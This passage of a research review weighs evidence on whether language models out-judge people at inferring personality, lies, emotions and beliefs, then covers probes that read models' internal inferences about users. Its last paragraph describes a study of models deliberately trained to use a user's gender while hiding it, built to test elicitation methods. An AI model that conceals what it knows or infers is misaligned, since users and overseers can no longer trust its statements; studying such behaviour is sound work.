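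Earlier programs trained on people's questionnaire scores averaged 0.37 on the same kind of text. This suggests that the posts contain more information about personality than GPT-4 used when asked without examples. Peters and Matz also found that GPT-4 exaggerated the difference in agreeableness between women and men. It rated women as more agreeable by a gap about six times as large as in the self-reports, relative to the spread of the scores. Women reported more neuroticism than men, but GPT-4's ratings showed no significant difference. Adjusting for gender left the correlations almost unchanged, so the exaggerated gap did not explain the model's accuracy.

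For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them. The friends' answers correlated with the self-reports at an average of 0.30, and Peters and Matz conclude that the models are on a par with human observers. With only 68 people, however, the true value behind a correlation of 0.30 on one trait could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.50. The friends' 0.30 is also a weak human baseline because the questionnaire was so short.

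Peters, Moran Cerf and Matz had 600 Americans chat with GPT-4 in a later experiment described by Di Cursi and colleagues. When they told the model to assess the person's personality during the conversation, its ratings correlated with a questionnaire at about 0.44 to 0.45 on average. It did worst when it acted as an ordinary assistant. The improvement need not mean that the model had become better at reading people, because an interviewer who can ask about parties and deadlines gets better evidence than a reader of old posts. A human interviewer would have the same advantage, so a fair comparison would have people conduct the chats too.

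Even 0.45 is close to what researchers expected from older methods. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) put the credible upper limit for correlations between predicted and self-reported traits at 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait. It also found that programs that predict traits from text did much worse on kinds of text they had not been trained on.

Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-4's result with Facebook posts. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of users' activity. The correlations, averaged over both models and both years, ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. They would be lower without a correction for noise in the ten-item questionnaire.

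| Who judged | Evidence | People judged | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers (Derner and colleagues) | Four short letters | 155 | about 0 to 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 (Derner and colleagues) | The same letters | 155 | about 0 to 0.16 |
| Partners (Derner and colleagues) | Personal acquaintance | 155 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| GPT-4 (Peters and Matz) | 200 Facebook updates | 1,000 | 0.31 on average |
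| Friends (Peters and Matz) | Personal acquaintance | 68 | 0.30 on average |
| GPT-4 (Peters, Cerf and Matz) | Chats meant to assess personality | 600 | about 0.44 to 0.45 on average |

### Streams of thought and video diaries

The strongest claim for models comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They collected spontaneous streams of thought from one group and daily video diaries from another, more than 160 people in all. Seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, then used the words to score each person on the Big Five traits. The researchers report that these scores agreed with self-reports about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do, or better, and that they matched or beat purpose-built programs. The average of all the models' scores agreed best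 with self-reports, as expected if the models make partly different mistakes.

The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the models' scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did, but later states that the study did not test how well AI compares with friends or family. Both statements can be true if the researchers compared their models with figures from earlier studies of other people and their friends. This comparison is much weaker than asking the participants' own friends, because how closely friends' ratings match self-ratings varies with the questionnaire, the trait and the length of the friendship.

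The instructions may also have favoured the models. The researchers asked the models to answer the personality questions as each person would, whereas friends who fill in a questionnaire usually give their own honest opinion of the person. If a man describes himself as calm but his diary suggests otherwise, a model following the instructions should answer "calm", while a candid friend would not. The model would then agree better with his self-report without judging his personality any more accurately. Asking friends to predict his answers would give them the same task as the model.

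The source of the text may explain why these results are better than those from Facebook. Someone writing a stream of thought has no audience to impress, and a diary entry describes what somebody did and felt that day. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* reviews earlier work and likewise finds that interviews and other long conversations have given better results than social media posts. But Di Cursi and colleagues describe a test of GPT-4 on fifteen-minute interviews with 102 people in which most correlations were zero or negative, and only agreeableness reached 0.25. That test used a ten-item questionnaire, which is a noisy measure, but noise alone would not reduce a strong correlation to zero.

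### Yes-or-no tests

Di Cursi and colleagues got much less favourable results for models when they asked GPT-4 and four small open models whether a text showed a trait, yes or no. They compared the answers with labels based on the writers' questionnaire scores. The texts were long student essays, the combined Facebook posts of about 250 users, and Reddit comments with a median length of 25 words. They ran 135 experiments, one for each combination of model, trait, set of texts and prompt they tried. The model reached an F1 of 0.5 for both the "yes" and the "no" answers in only 13 of them. Tossing a coin would achieve this if half the writers had the trait. The researchers conclude that such models are not ready to judge personality without further training.

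Their most balanced result was 60.8% accuracy on agreeableness, from Mistral, a small model, reading Facebook posts. GPT-4 got 59.3% on the same trait in the essays. A correlation of 0.3 would give about 60% accuracy, so at their best these models extracted roughly as much information as the models Peters and Matz tested. Picking the best of 135 experiments inflates the result, particularly with only 250 people.

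Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. In the essays, for instance, a small Llama model labelled 84% of the writers who had the openness trait as open, along with 70% of those who did not. It could tell the groups apart to some extent, but it applied the label far too often. A tendency to rate everyone highly doesn't lower a correlation, but it does lower the score when answers are marked yes or no. Yes-or-no scoring is more relevant to an employer screening applicants, because the bias would affect whom they select. Correlation is a fairer measure of whether the model can detect anything about the author.

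The small models also had instructions to evaluate the content of the text and not the person, because many models refuse to assess people. Evaluating the content is a different task from judging what the author is like. No people took the test. A model that scores 60% is a poor judge of personality, but the strangers who read the Czech letters were poor judges too.

Further training seems to help. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared several ways of scoring people's answers to open questions and found that models working without examples did worst. Agreement with self-reports rose as the researchers adapted the models more closely to the task. But Wright and colleagues found that models without such training could match specially built programs. The two studies used different texts and models, and it is not clear which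 difference matters.

### Public figures and public opinion

*Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) reports much higher correlations. ChatGPT-4 rated 226 well-known people on the Big Five, and its ratings correlated with the average ratings of 600 human judges at 0.76 to 0.87, depending on the trait. Individual judges' ratings correlated with that average at only 0.56 to 0.66. These correlations measure agreement with the average human rating, so they don't show that the model judges personality more accurately than people do.

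Cao and Kosinski, however, scored the model against the judges' average opinion, and none of the public figures filled in a questionnaire for the study. If the judges thought a shy actor was outgoing, a model that rated the actor as shy would score worse. The researchers even prompted the model to rate how far "most people would agree" with each statement. They state clearly that they were predicting how the public sees these people, and they note that such opinions may be inaccurate.

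ChatGPT-4 rated the Zodiac Killer, an American murderer whom the police never identified, among the least extraverted people. Nobody knows how extraverted he was, but the model's rating and the judges' ratings can still agree because both are based on the same stories about him.

The model probably outperforms individual judges because it learned from many articles and comments about famous people, which averages out the noise in individual opinions. It received only a name and none of the person's writing, so the result shows that it has learned people's reputations, not that it can infer personality from text.

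The same problem can affect tests on private individuals. Peters and Matz found that the models' ratings of users' conscientiousness agreed more with ratings by the users' friends than either agreed with the users' own ratings. The friends and the models may have seen something that the users would not admit, or they may have shared a mistaken idea of how conscientious people write and behave. We cannot tell which from self-reports.

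### Behaviour as the answer key

Psychologists also check a judgment by asking whether it agrees with other judgments and whether it predicts behaviour (*The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, W. W. Norton). If you judge a student to be conscientious and she arrives on time for almost every class over the next three semesters, you were probably right, even if her questionnaire answers suggested otherwise.

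Judging accuracy by behaviour instead of questionnaires could change how people and models rank. An employee might rate himself as well organised but tell an interviewer about three missed deadlines. A model that rated him low on conscientiousness would disagree with his questionnaire but might predict his later work correctly. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* offers a little evidence that models pick up such information. A chatbot interviewed people about how they had behaved in particular situations. Adding language models' scores to the people's own questionnaire scores somewhat improved predictions of work-related outcomes. Short or vague answers made the models' scores less accurate.

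Wright and colleagues also found that their models' scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health. According to the university, this included stress, social behaviour and whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment. Some of these may be easier to predict than they sound, since a person who talks about therapy in a diary has largely revealed whether they sought treatment. Nobody yet knows whether the models could predict careers, relationships or health better than self-reports do, or whether they use the same clues as people.

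To answer the main question, researchers could ask strangers, friends and a current model to rate the same people, with the strangers and the model reading the same text. They would then compare all the ratings with something like attendance records a year later. The friends' ratings would show how much can be known about a person, and the strangers' ratings would show how much of that an ordinary reader can learn from the text.

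## Feelings, intentions and lies: tests with an answer key

A person's mood or intention can change from one message to the next, so a questionnaire about their usual character can't serve as the answer key. Researchers need to know what the writer felt or intended at the time. They come closest with lies, because they can stage events themselves or tell people when to lie. For feelings, they usually have to rely on the writer's own report. Many tests of emotional understanding use imaginary people, and the test's designers decide what those people would feel.

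### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would usually have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. Fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%, and the best group averaged 73%. Police officers and others whose work involves spotting lies did not do significantly better.

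Most of these judges watched recordings with sound, but in experiments that compared formats directly, people did about as well with written transcripts as with sound recordings or video with sound. They did worse with silent video. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people look for signs of torment in a liar's face, and that honest people often show the same signs.

Psychologists say people miss these lies because they assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This works well in ordinary life, where most statements are honest, but badly in an experiment where half of them are lies.

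The answer key in these experiments is sometimes less reliable than it seems. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports on programs that detect lies from words. The researchers could check whether the statements were true in only 36 of them, for example because participants described an object or took part in a staged crime. In 110 reports, the researchers told people whether to lie and trusted them to comply. A participant told to invent a holiday may describe a real one and change the dates, so most of the "lie" is true.

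In another 75 reports, the researchers inferred who was lying, some from court decisions, which can be wrong, and others from readers' impressions. A program scored against readers' impressions cannot score higher than those readers, for the same reason that GPT-4 could not beat the people who labelled the Reddit profiles.

### Programs trained on labelled lies

Most lie detectors in the review were programs trained on statements labelled true or false. Their pooled accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to be comparable with a test where half the statements are lies. That is about 20 points above Bond and DePaulo's human average, but the people and the programs mostly judged different statements.

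Programs also do better than people when both judge the same material. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with transcripts of interviews that included unexpected questions. Ordinary readers were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. Programs reached 69.4% using clues suggested by psychological theory and 77.3% using clues drawn from the data.

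In another experiment, for *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on 1,536 labelled statements. It was right about 66.9% of the statements held back from its training, while people were right about 46% of the time on the same task. In *To Tell The Truth*, Hazra and Majumder (2023) found that their best programs did about as well as people, even though the programs had only the words of a conversation, while the people had taken part in it and could see and hear the speakers.

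The programs had an advantage in all these tests because researchers had trained them on hundreds of statements with the correct answers attached, whereas people rarely find out which strangers have lied to them. People also do much better when they follow a method. According to the review by Loconte and colleagues, trained people who score a statement for particular features, such as the kind and amount of detail, reach about 70%. That is within a few points of the average program, but many of these human results come from small samples and from methods tested on the same data used to develop them.

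In a reanalysis of interviews with unexpected questions, *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* found that unaided people judging the interviews were right 62% of the time, while statistical formulas applied to coded features of the transcripts were right 78% of the time. This suggests that the judges missed evidence in the words. The older research on clinical judgment that Cunningham cites found the same pattern.

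Programs do worse on lies like those people tell in everyday life. Nearly two-thirds of the reports in the review dealt with outright fabrication, but many real lies are a false detail in a true story. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), the best model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained further on the task, reached 64% accuracy on such accounts, while a program that only counted words reached 55%. Programs also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. They dropped nearly five points on average when researchers tested them on a different set of statements, and some did no better than guessing when they moved from lies about opinions to lies about plans.

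Letting a person make the final decision does not seem to help. In an earlier experiment that Loconte, Monaro and colleagues describe, a program was right 69% of the time by itself, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its answers. Loconte and colleagues then showed 373 people the verdicts of a simulated AI system. Participants departed from the verdicts more when the stated confidence was higher, especially if the verdict was that someone was lying. Accusing a person is socially risky, and many participants overestimated their own skill.

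### Models that are simply asked

A general-purpose model can judge honesty without labelled examples. Human readers also get none, so comparing the two this way is fairer, and the models' advantage is much less consistent in these comparisons.

Markowitz and Hancock (2023), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, asked people and several early chatbots for nearly 1,000 judgments of whether statements were true. People were right 50% to 53% of the time and called 59% to 64% of the statements true. The models called 67% to 99% of them true, depending on the model and the wording of the question.

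Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, repeated part of this work with eight newer models. They used 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented, and three versions of the question. OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step before it answers, was right 67% of the time when the question was neutral and 74.5% of the time when the question included a warning that the review might be deceptive. GPT-4.1, which does not reason this way, called 94.5% of the reviews truthful when the question was neutral and was right only 54.5% of the time.

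The score of 74.5% is the best of 24 combinations of model and question, and with 200 reviews it has a margin of error of about six points. It is still well above the usual human score, but Barkett and colleagues took their human figures from earlier studies and did not ask anyone to read these 200 reviews. Step-by-step reasoning did not always help in their tests. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was right only 52.5% of the time on the neutral question, slightly less often than the same company's ordinary model.

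People were clearly better at detecting lies than Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in some of the experiments in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025). In twelve experiments, the model played invented human judges and assessed whether people in recordings were lying. It did best on statements about friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time. In interviews about cheating, it classified more than three-quarters of the people as liars. Human judges are right more than 70% of the time on one set of interviews, but the model was right only 15.9% of the time on that set when the mix of liars and honest people was realistic.

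These were audio and video recordings, and the model was small even for its time, so the result does not settle what a strong model can do with text. It does show that people can score above 54%. When an interviewer asks good questions, the answers can give a human judge much more evidence than a prepared statement would.

### Separating bias from ability

In a test with equal numbers of truths and lies, a model that calls everything true scores 50%, about the same as one that answers at random. A low score can therefore mean either that the model can't tell lies from truths or that it gives one answer too often.

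Suppose every statement gives the judge some impression of honesty, and these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for truths and one for lies. The judge says "true" whenever the impression is above some threshold. Raising the threshold catches more lies but also rejects more truths. If a judge gets a share *T* of the truths and a share *L* of the lies right, a threshold midway between the curves would give an accuracy of

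$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(T)+\Phi^{-1}(L)}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published results. The figure of 53% for BERT's accuracy on truths follows from its overall accuracy and its accuracy on lies.

| Judge | Truths right | Lies right | Average | Average without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Bond and DePaulo) | 61% | 47% | 54% | about 55% |
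| Claude 3.5 Haiku, neutral question (Barkett and colleagues) | 92% | 33% | 62.5% | 69% |
| o3, neutral question (Barkett and colleagues) | 75% | 59% | 67% | 67% |
| o3, warned of deception (Barkett and colleagues) | 74% | 75% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| BERT, trained on labelled statements | 53% | 81% | 67% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one experiment (Markowitz and Levine) | 19.5% | 85.8% | 53% | 54% |

On the neutral question, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was right less often than o3 only because it was so reluctant to call anyone a liar. Without that bias, its estimated accuracy is slightly higher than o3's. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) gives Gemini's results for one of the twelve experiments. They look very poor because Gemini accused most of the honest people, but it separated truths from lies about as well as the average person in Bond and DePaulo's review. These bias-adjusted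 estimates depend on the bell-curve assumption and become unreliable when a judge gives almost the same answer every time.

The direction of the bias depends on the task as well as the model. Most chat models lean towards "true" when they read hotel reviews, while Gemini leaned towards "lie" when it judged interrogations. Changing the prompt can reduce the bias. Barkett and colleagues report that in the earlier experiments GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 51% to 61% after researchers told it half the statements were lies.

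Bias matters more outside the laboratory, where lies are less common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 insurance claims are dishonest. A judge as accurate as o3 at its best would catch about 38 of them but would also accuse 247 honest claimants, so only about one accusation in eight would be correct. An insurer might still use such a judge to decide which claims to check first, but not which to refuse.

### Whether the words contain the lie

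In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) suspect that lies often leave no trace in the text, so no reader could detect them. They also suspect that earlier lie-detection programs succeeded mostly by exploiting accidents in how researchers had collected the statements.

The genuine hotel reviews, for example, came from TripAdvisor, while crowd workers wrote the fake ones. A program could therefore score well by detecting differences between travellers and crowd workers, even if those differences have nothing to do with lying. According to Loconte and colleagues' literature review, about a quarter of the reports on lie-detecting programs used data from this family of hotel reviews. The hotel reviews have also been public for years, so they may have been in a model's training data, perhaps with their labels.

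Velutharambath and colleagues collected a different kind of lie. They asked people to argue for a statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, even if it was factually correct. For example, someone who thinks bats are blind but argues that they can see is being deceptive, even though the claim is true. For two of the three sets of arguments, the researchers asked about the writer's belief both before and after writing, because people can persuade themselves as they argue.

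On these arguments in German and English, every kind of program tested did little better than guessing, including some that had done well on other sets of lies. Language models, including larger ones, called most of the arguments honest. Asking them to reason step by step made them lean towards calling the arguments dishonest. In their explanations, the models often treated a correct fact or a personal opinion as a sign of honesty, which is the mistake this test exposes.

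This is strong evidence that a high score on one set of lies does not mean a program can recognise lying in general, but it does not prove that text never reveals a lie. One of the best-known clues is that made-up experiences tend to contain fewer details that a reader could check. Someone who argues for a view they reject does not have to invent an experience, so these arguments lack that clue, but it might still expose an invented alibi.

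Hidden intentions can also show in conversation. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) describes a test using Mafia, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the others. The rules assign each player a role, so there is a firm answer key. A language model that read transcripts of human games identified the secret players more often than chance, so the transcripts contained usable clues. Human readers might have found them too.

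### What someone was thinking

Empathic accuracy is psychologists' term for the ability to follow another person's passing thoughts. In the classic procedure, developed by William Ickes, two people have a conversation on camera. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a particular thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. A judge later watches the recording, which stops at the same points, and writes a guess about what the person was thinking.

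Raters compare each guess with the person's own note and give 2 points if the two mean essentially the same thing, 1 if they are similar and 0 if they differ. The judge's score is the percentage of possible points earned. With 30 stops, a judge with four full matches and seven partial ones earns 15 points out of 60, or 25%. Even close friends usually score well below 50%.

The answer key comes from the person who had the thoughts, so a model could beat every human judge. But that person may leave out embarrassing thoughts, and watching the recording may change what they remember. Researchers could easily adapt the procedure to text by giving people and models the same transcript with the stops marked, but good comparisons of this kind are hard to find.

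The closest result comes from Li and colleagues, who found that language models were better than outside readers at matching the labels social media users gave their own emotions. But choosing from a list of emotions is easier than saying what someone was thinking.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) shows how much the choice of answer key can matter. People who had sought emotional support reported how far they felt understood, accepted and cared for. Crowd workers and trained experts then rated the same exchanges. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two sets of ratings agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Typical agreement with the support seekers was 0.33 for the crowd workers and 0.11 for the experts.

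A researcher who wanted the best answer key would probably choose the experts' ratings. A model that copied the experts perfectly would then score 100%, but it would agree less with the support seekers than an untrained crowd worker does. The experts may not have misunderstood anyone, since the support seekers gave mostly high ratings and kappa is lower when one judge is consistently stricter. Experts may also notice good technique that the support seeker doesn't. But how well someone listened by professional standards is a different question from how well the other person felt understood, and only the second is about the other person's state of mind.

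### Emotional intelligence and situational judgement

The largest reported leads for language models over people come from tests where no real person had the feeling in question. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests. The models, which included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, averaged 81%, compared with a human average of 56%.

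The human figure comes from the studies in which psychologists first tried out the tests, so the people and the models did not take them in the same experiment. It is also an average, so the result is superhuman only in Cunningham's weak sense. There is some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-4o also beats a stronger human baseline on one of these tests, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that it outscored even people with formal training in psychology.

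The questions usually describe a short scene and ask what the character feels, or what someone should do about it. Here is an invented example: "A storm cancels Maya's flight, and she misses her sister's wedding. What is she most likely to feel?" The accepted answer might be sadness rather than anger, because a common theory of emotion says people feel anger when somebody is to blame. A model trained on many psychology textbooks and novels is well prepared for such a question.

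A real Maya may be furious with herself for booking the last flight. Suppose that of 100 people who miss a wedding like this, 70 are mainly sad and 30 mainly angry. A judge who always answers "sad" gets full marks on the test but is right about only 70 of the people. A better reader might spot most of the angry ones from their messages, but would score no higher. A high score therefore shows knowledge of how people usually feel, or of how psychologists think they feel. A good reader starts from that knowledge and then uses what each person writes to judge how that person feels.

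Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the tests, then gave the old and new versions to 467 people in all. The new tests were about as difficult as the originals. Writing plausible scenes with answers that people accept requires a thorough grasp of the conventions, but again the test-taker is not reading a real person.

Some scoring rules favour models in another way. On the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, people describe how they and another person would feel in a scene, and earn more points for naming specific and varied emotions. "I'd feel bad" earns less than "I'd be disappointed and a little envious, though pleased for her." According to *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97, compared with averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women. A person who understands the scene but writes a short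 answer loses points, and chatbots seldom write short answers.

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, people did better than models on one measure, a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings. But the questionnaire asks test-takers to describe themselves, so a model's answers are not evidence of how accurately it reads people.

Situational judgement tests, which employers use to choose staff, have the same limitation as the emotional intelligence tests. A typical question describes a conflict at work and asks for the best response, as judged by experts. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) found in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* that some chatbots chose better than people did. But someone can know that it is best to speak to an upset colleague in private without knowing why the colleague is upset, or even noticing that they are.

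### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend, especially when they know less than you do. In the best-known test, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and then somebody else moves it. The test-taker must say where the character will look for it. The right answer follows from the story, so the answer key does not depend on anyone's opinion about feelings. But the character is fictional, and the story usually states everything the test-taker needs.

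*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on a set of such tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse than people at recognising a faux pas, such as when a guest insults curtains without knowing that the host has just bought them. That was the only test on which Llama 2 beat people.

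Follow-up tests reversed the apparent ranking of Llama 2 and GPT-4. Llama 2 tended to say that the speaker didn't know the relevant fact, whatever the story implied, and this is the right answer for every faux pas. GPT-4 usually declined to say whether the speaker knew, because the story didn't state it. When the researchers asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, GPT-4 answered well. Llama 2's earlier success and GPT-4's earlier failure had both come from habits of answering, much like the biases in lie detection.

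Small changes to the stories also exposed weaknesses. In one standard item, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. Tomer Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would expect chocolate, although she could see the popcorn. It made similar mistakes when Sam couldn't read the label, and even when she had filled the bag herself.

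The model had probably learned how such stories usually end, and did not work out what Sam could see. Ullman argues that these failures should count for more than a high average score, since a person who understood the original story would find the changed ones easier. This is a serious objection, but people also make mistakes when a familiar puzzle changes slightly, so a fair test would also give the altered stories to people.

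Later models had a different weakness. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on short stories in which a character lacks an important fact. In one, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy. Most models, including GPT-4o, correctly answered that the shopper didn't know about the mould, but they were much worse at predicting that she would pay for the can instead of reporting the mould. Their predictions improved greatly when the prompt included their earlier answer about what she knew.

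All these models are old, so their mistakes are poor evidence of what a current model would do. The experiments are more useful as a guide to designing a convincing test, which would need new stories, altered versions of each one, and people who answer questions about all of them.

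## Ability that human labels fail to bring out

Researchers usually score a model on the answers it states. These scores are only a lower limit on what the model has inferred, because it may have detected signs that an author is a woman and still answer "man". Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation. If the author-profiling tests elicited this ability poorly, models may be further ahead of human judges than their scores suggest.

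### Why a stated answer can fall short

A model trained to imitate people may give the answer a typical person would give, as in Cunningham's example of the two prompts about Venus. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports errors that look like this, in which six leading models misjudged the ages of writers whose style went against the stereotype for their age. However, the test used only three texts, and the errors don't show that the models had inferred the true ages. Formal writing tends to come from older people, so a judge with no better evidence should guess that a formal text has an older writer, and will be wrong about a teenager who writes formally.

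Training a model as an assistant can also discourage it from guessing. *DAIQ* (2025) audits how often models infer people's demographic traits from the questions they ask, and treats fewer guesses as better. One reason is that other software might store a guess where the user can't see or correct it. A developer who trains a model to guess less may make it do worse on author profiling tests even though its inferences have not changed. *Language Models Model Us* gave GPT-3.5 little room to refuse by telling it that its job was to help determine information about authors and that it could answer only with one of the words provided.

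The labels people use to teach a model the task may also be wrong. In their blog post *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues warn that training on human judgments might teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. If annotators label every post about baking as written by a woman, a base model that could judge the writer's gender more accurately may still learn to apply the stereotype.

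### Probes

As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of stages called layers. Only the final stage turns them into probabilities for the next token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the writer's gender, from the activations at one layer. If *x* is the list of activations and *θ* the list of weights the probe has learned, its estimated probability is

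$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x\cdot\theta}}$$

If the probe is right more often than the model's own answers, the model may have information that it doesn't state.

Researchers have found such gaps on subjects other than people. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified queries by the abilities needed to answer them. The probes got all three parts right for 94% of queries, compared with 68% when the model stated the classification. But part of this gap may reflect extra training, because the probes had learned from labelled queries while the model saw only four examples.

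The size of the gap also varies between models. *Inside-Out* (2025) scored three models' knowledge of facts from their activations and from their outputs. The activations gave the higher score in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Llama.

One explanation is that a model represents the right answer separately from the answer it will give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the model's choice. Both probes worked, and their predictions often differed. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found a similar separation when models judged whether mathematical problems had a solution.

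### A dashboard of the user

The best-known search for a model's representation of a person used an old model, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat to recover a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Because they had no large collection of real chats with users whose traits were known, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned trait, such as being male.

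To train the probes, the researchers added an unfinished sentence from the chatbot, "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last word. On conversations not used in training, the best probes correctly identified age group 98% of the time, gender 94%, education 96% and socioeconomic status 97%.

They also tested whether such patterns affected the chatbot's answers. They trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, then pushed the activations in the direction these probes associated with a certain kind of user. GPT-4 matched the resulting pair of answers to the right kinds of user in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the trait. In one example, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

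The researchers then built a dashboard that showed the probes' readings during a chat, and 19 people used it while asking about clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched what people had reported about themselves 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

All 19 participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Always answering "adult, college-educated, female" would therefore have been right at least 82% of the time, compared with 78% for the probes. The probes had no information about who had volunteered, but their result still gives no evidence that they could tell these users apart. Participants could also see the dashboard during some of the chats, which may have changed how they wrote.

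The words alone are enough to explain the high scores on the invented conversations, because language models wrote the invented users to reveal their traits. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a program on counts of short sequences in the text of the same conversations, without using Llama's activations. The program scored 92% to 98%, and the scores of Chen and colleagues' trait-reading probes all fell within its margins of error.

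Garg, an independent researcher, proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining room for improvement it uses:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe's score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score a simple reading of the text achieves, and the ceiling is the best possible score. With a floor of 95%, a probe at 97% and a ceiling of 100%, *U* is 0.4. If the true floor were two points higher, *U* would be 0, so this test is too easy to show whether the probe found anything beyond what the simple reading did. Some other probes beat the floor by a wide margin. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers to detect whether a statement is true reached 97% on Spanish translations, while the text-only program did no better than guessing.

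Garg concludes that the dashboard's accuracy figures neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user. The flight experiment is better evidence, because counting words cannot explain why changing the activations changes the answers. It shows that Llama could adapt its answers to a kind of user, but not how accurately it identifies real people.

### Newer work on how models represent users

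*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced which parts of a chat model's network contributed to its guess about a user. The researchers had the model begin its reply with a Wikipedia-style box of personal details. In one example, the user mentioned going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model had to fill in the gender field. The researchers call their data "relatively contrived", and the example tests whether the model applies a stereotype, not whether it can tell a real user's gender. But the format is useful for eliciting guesses, because a chat model that avoids commenting on a person may still complete a form.

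A model can also respond to how people write without responding to explicit signs of their gender. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied the style of messages and the name at the end. Probes on a small Llama model identified style features more than 97% of the time at best, but the name's gender only 72% of the time. Style affected the model's answers, but the name did not. The researchers averaged the activations over the whole message, which may have diluted the effect of a single name.

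Looking inside a model can reveal wrong or biased inferences about people as well as accurate ones. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured models' internal estimates of a user's expertise. A small Gemma model rated users described as White or Black higher than those described as Hispanic or Asian, although race and ethnicity were irrelevant to the task. A larger Gemma model favoured Black, Hispanic and low-income users. In the dashboard study, one man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the chatbot had inferred that he was a woman. The probe correctly detected this mistaken inference.

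Researchers can test elicitation methods on models deliberately trained to withhold information they can use. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use the user's gender while keeping it secret. To check that the training had worked, the researchers used 400 two-choice questions that never asked for the gender directly. One asked how much iron the user should get each day, since the recommended amount is higher for people who menstruate. Similar indirect questions might reveal what an ordinary chat model has inferred about an author.

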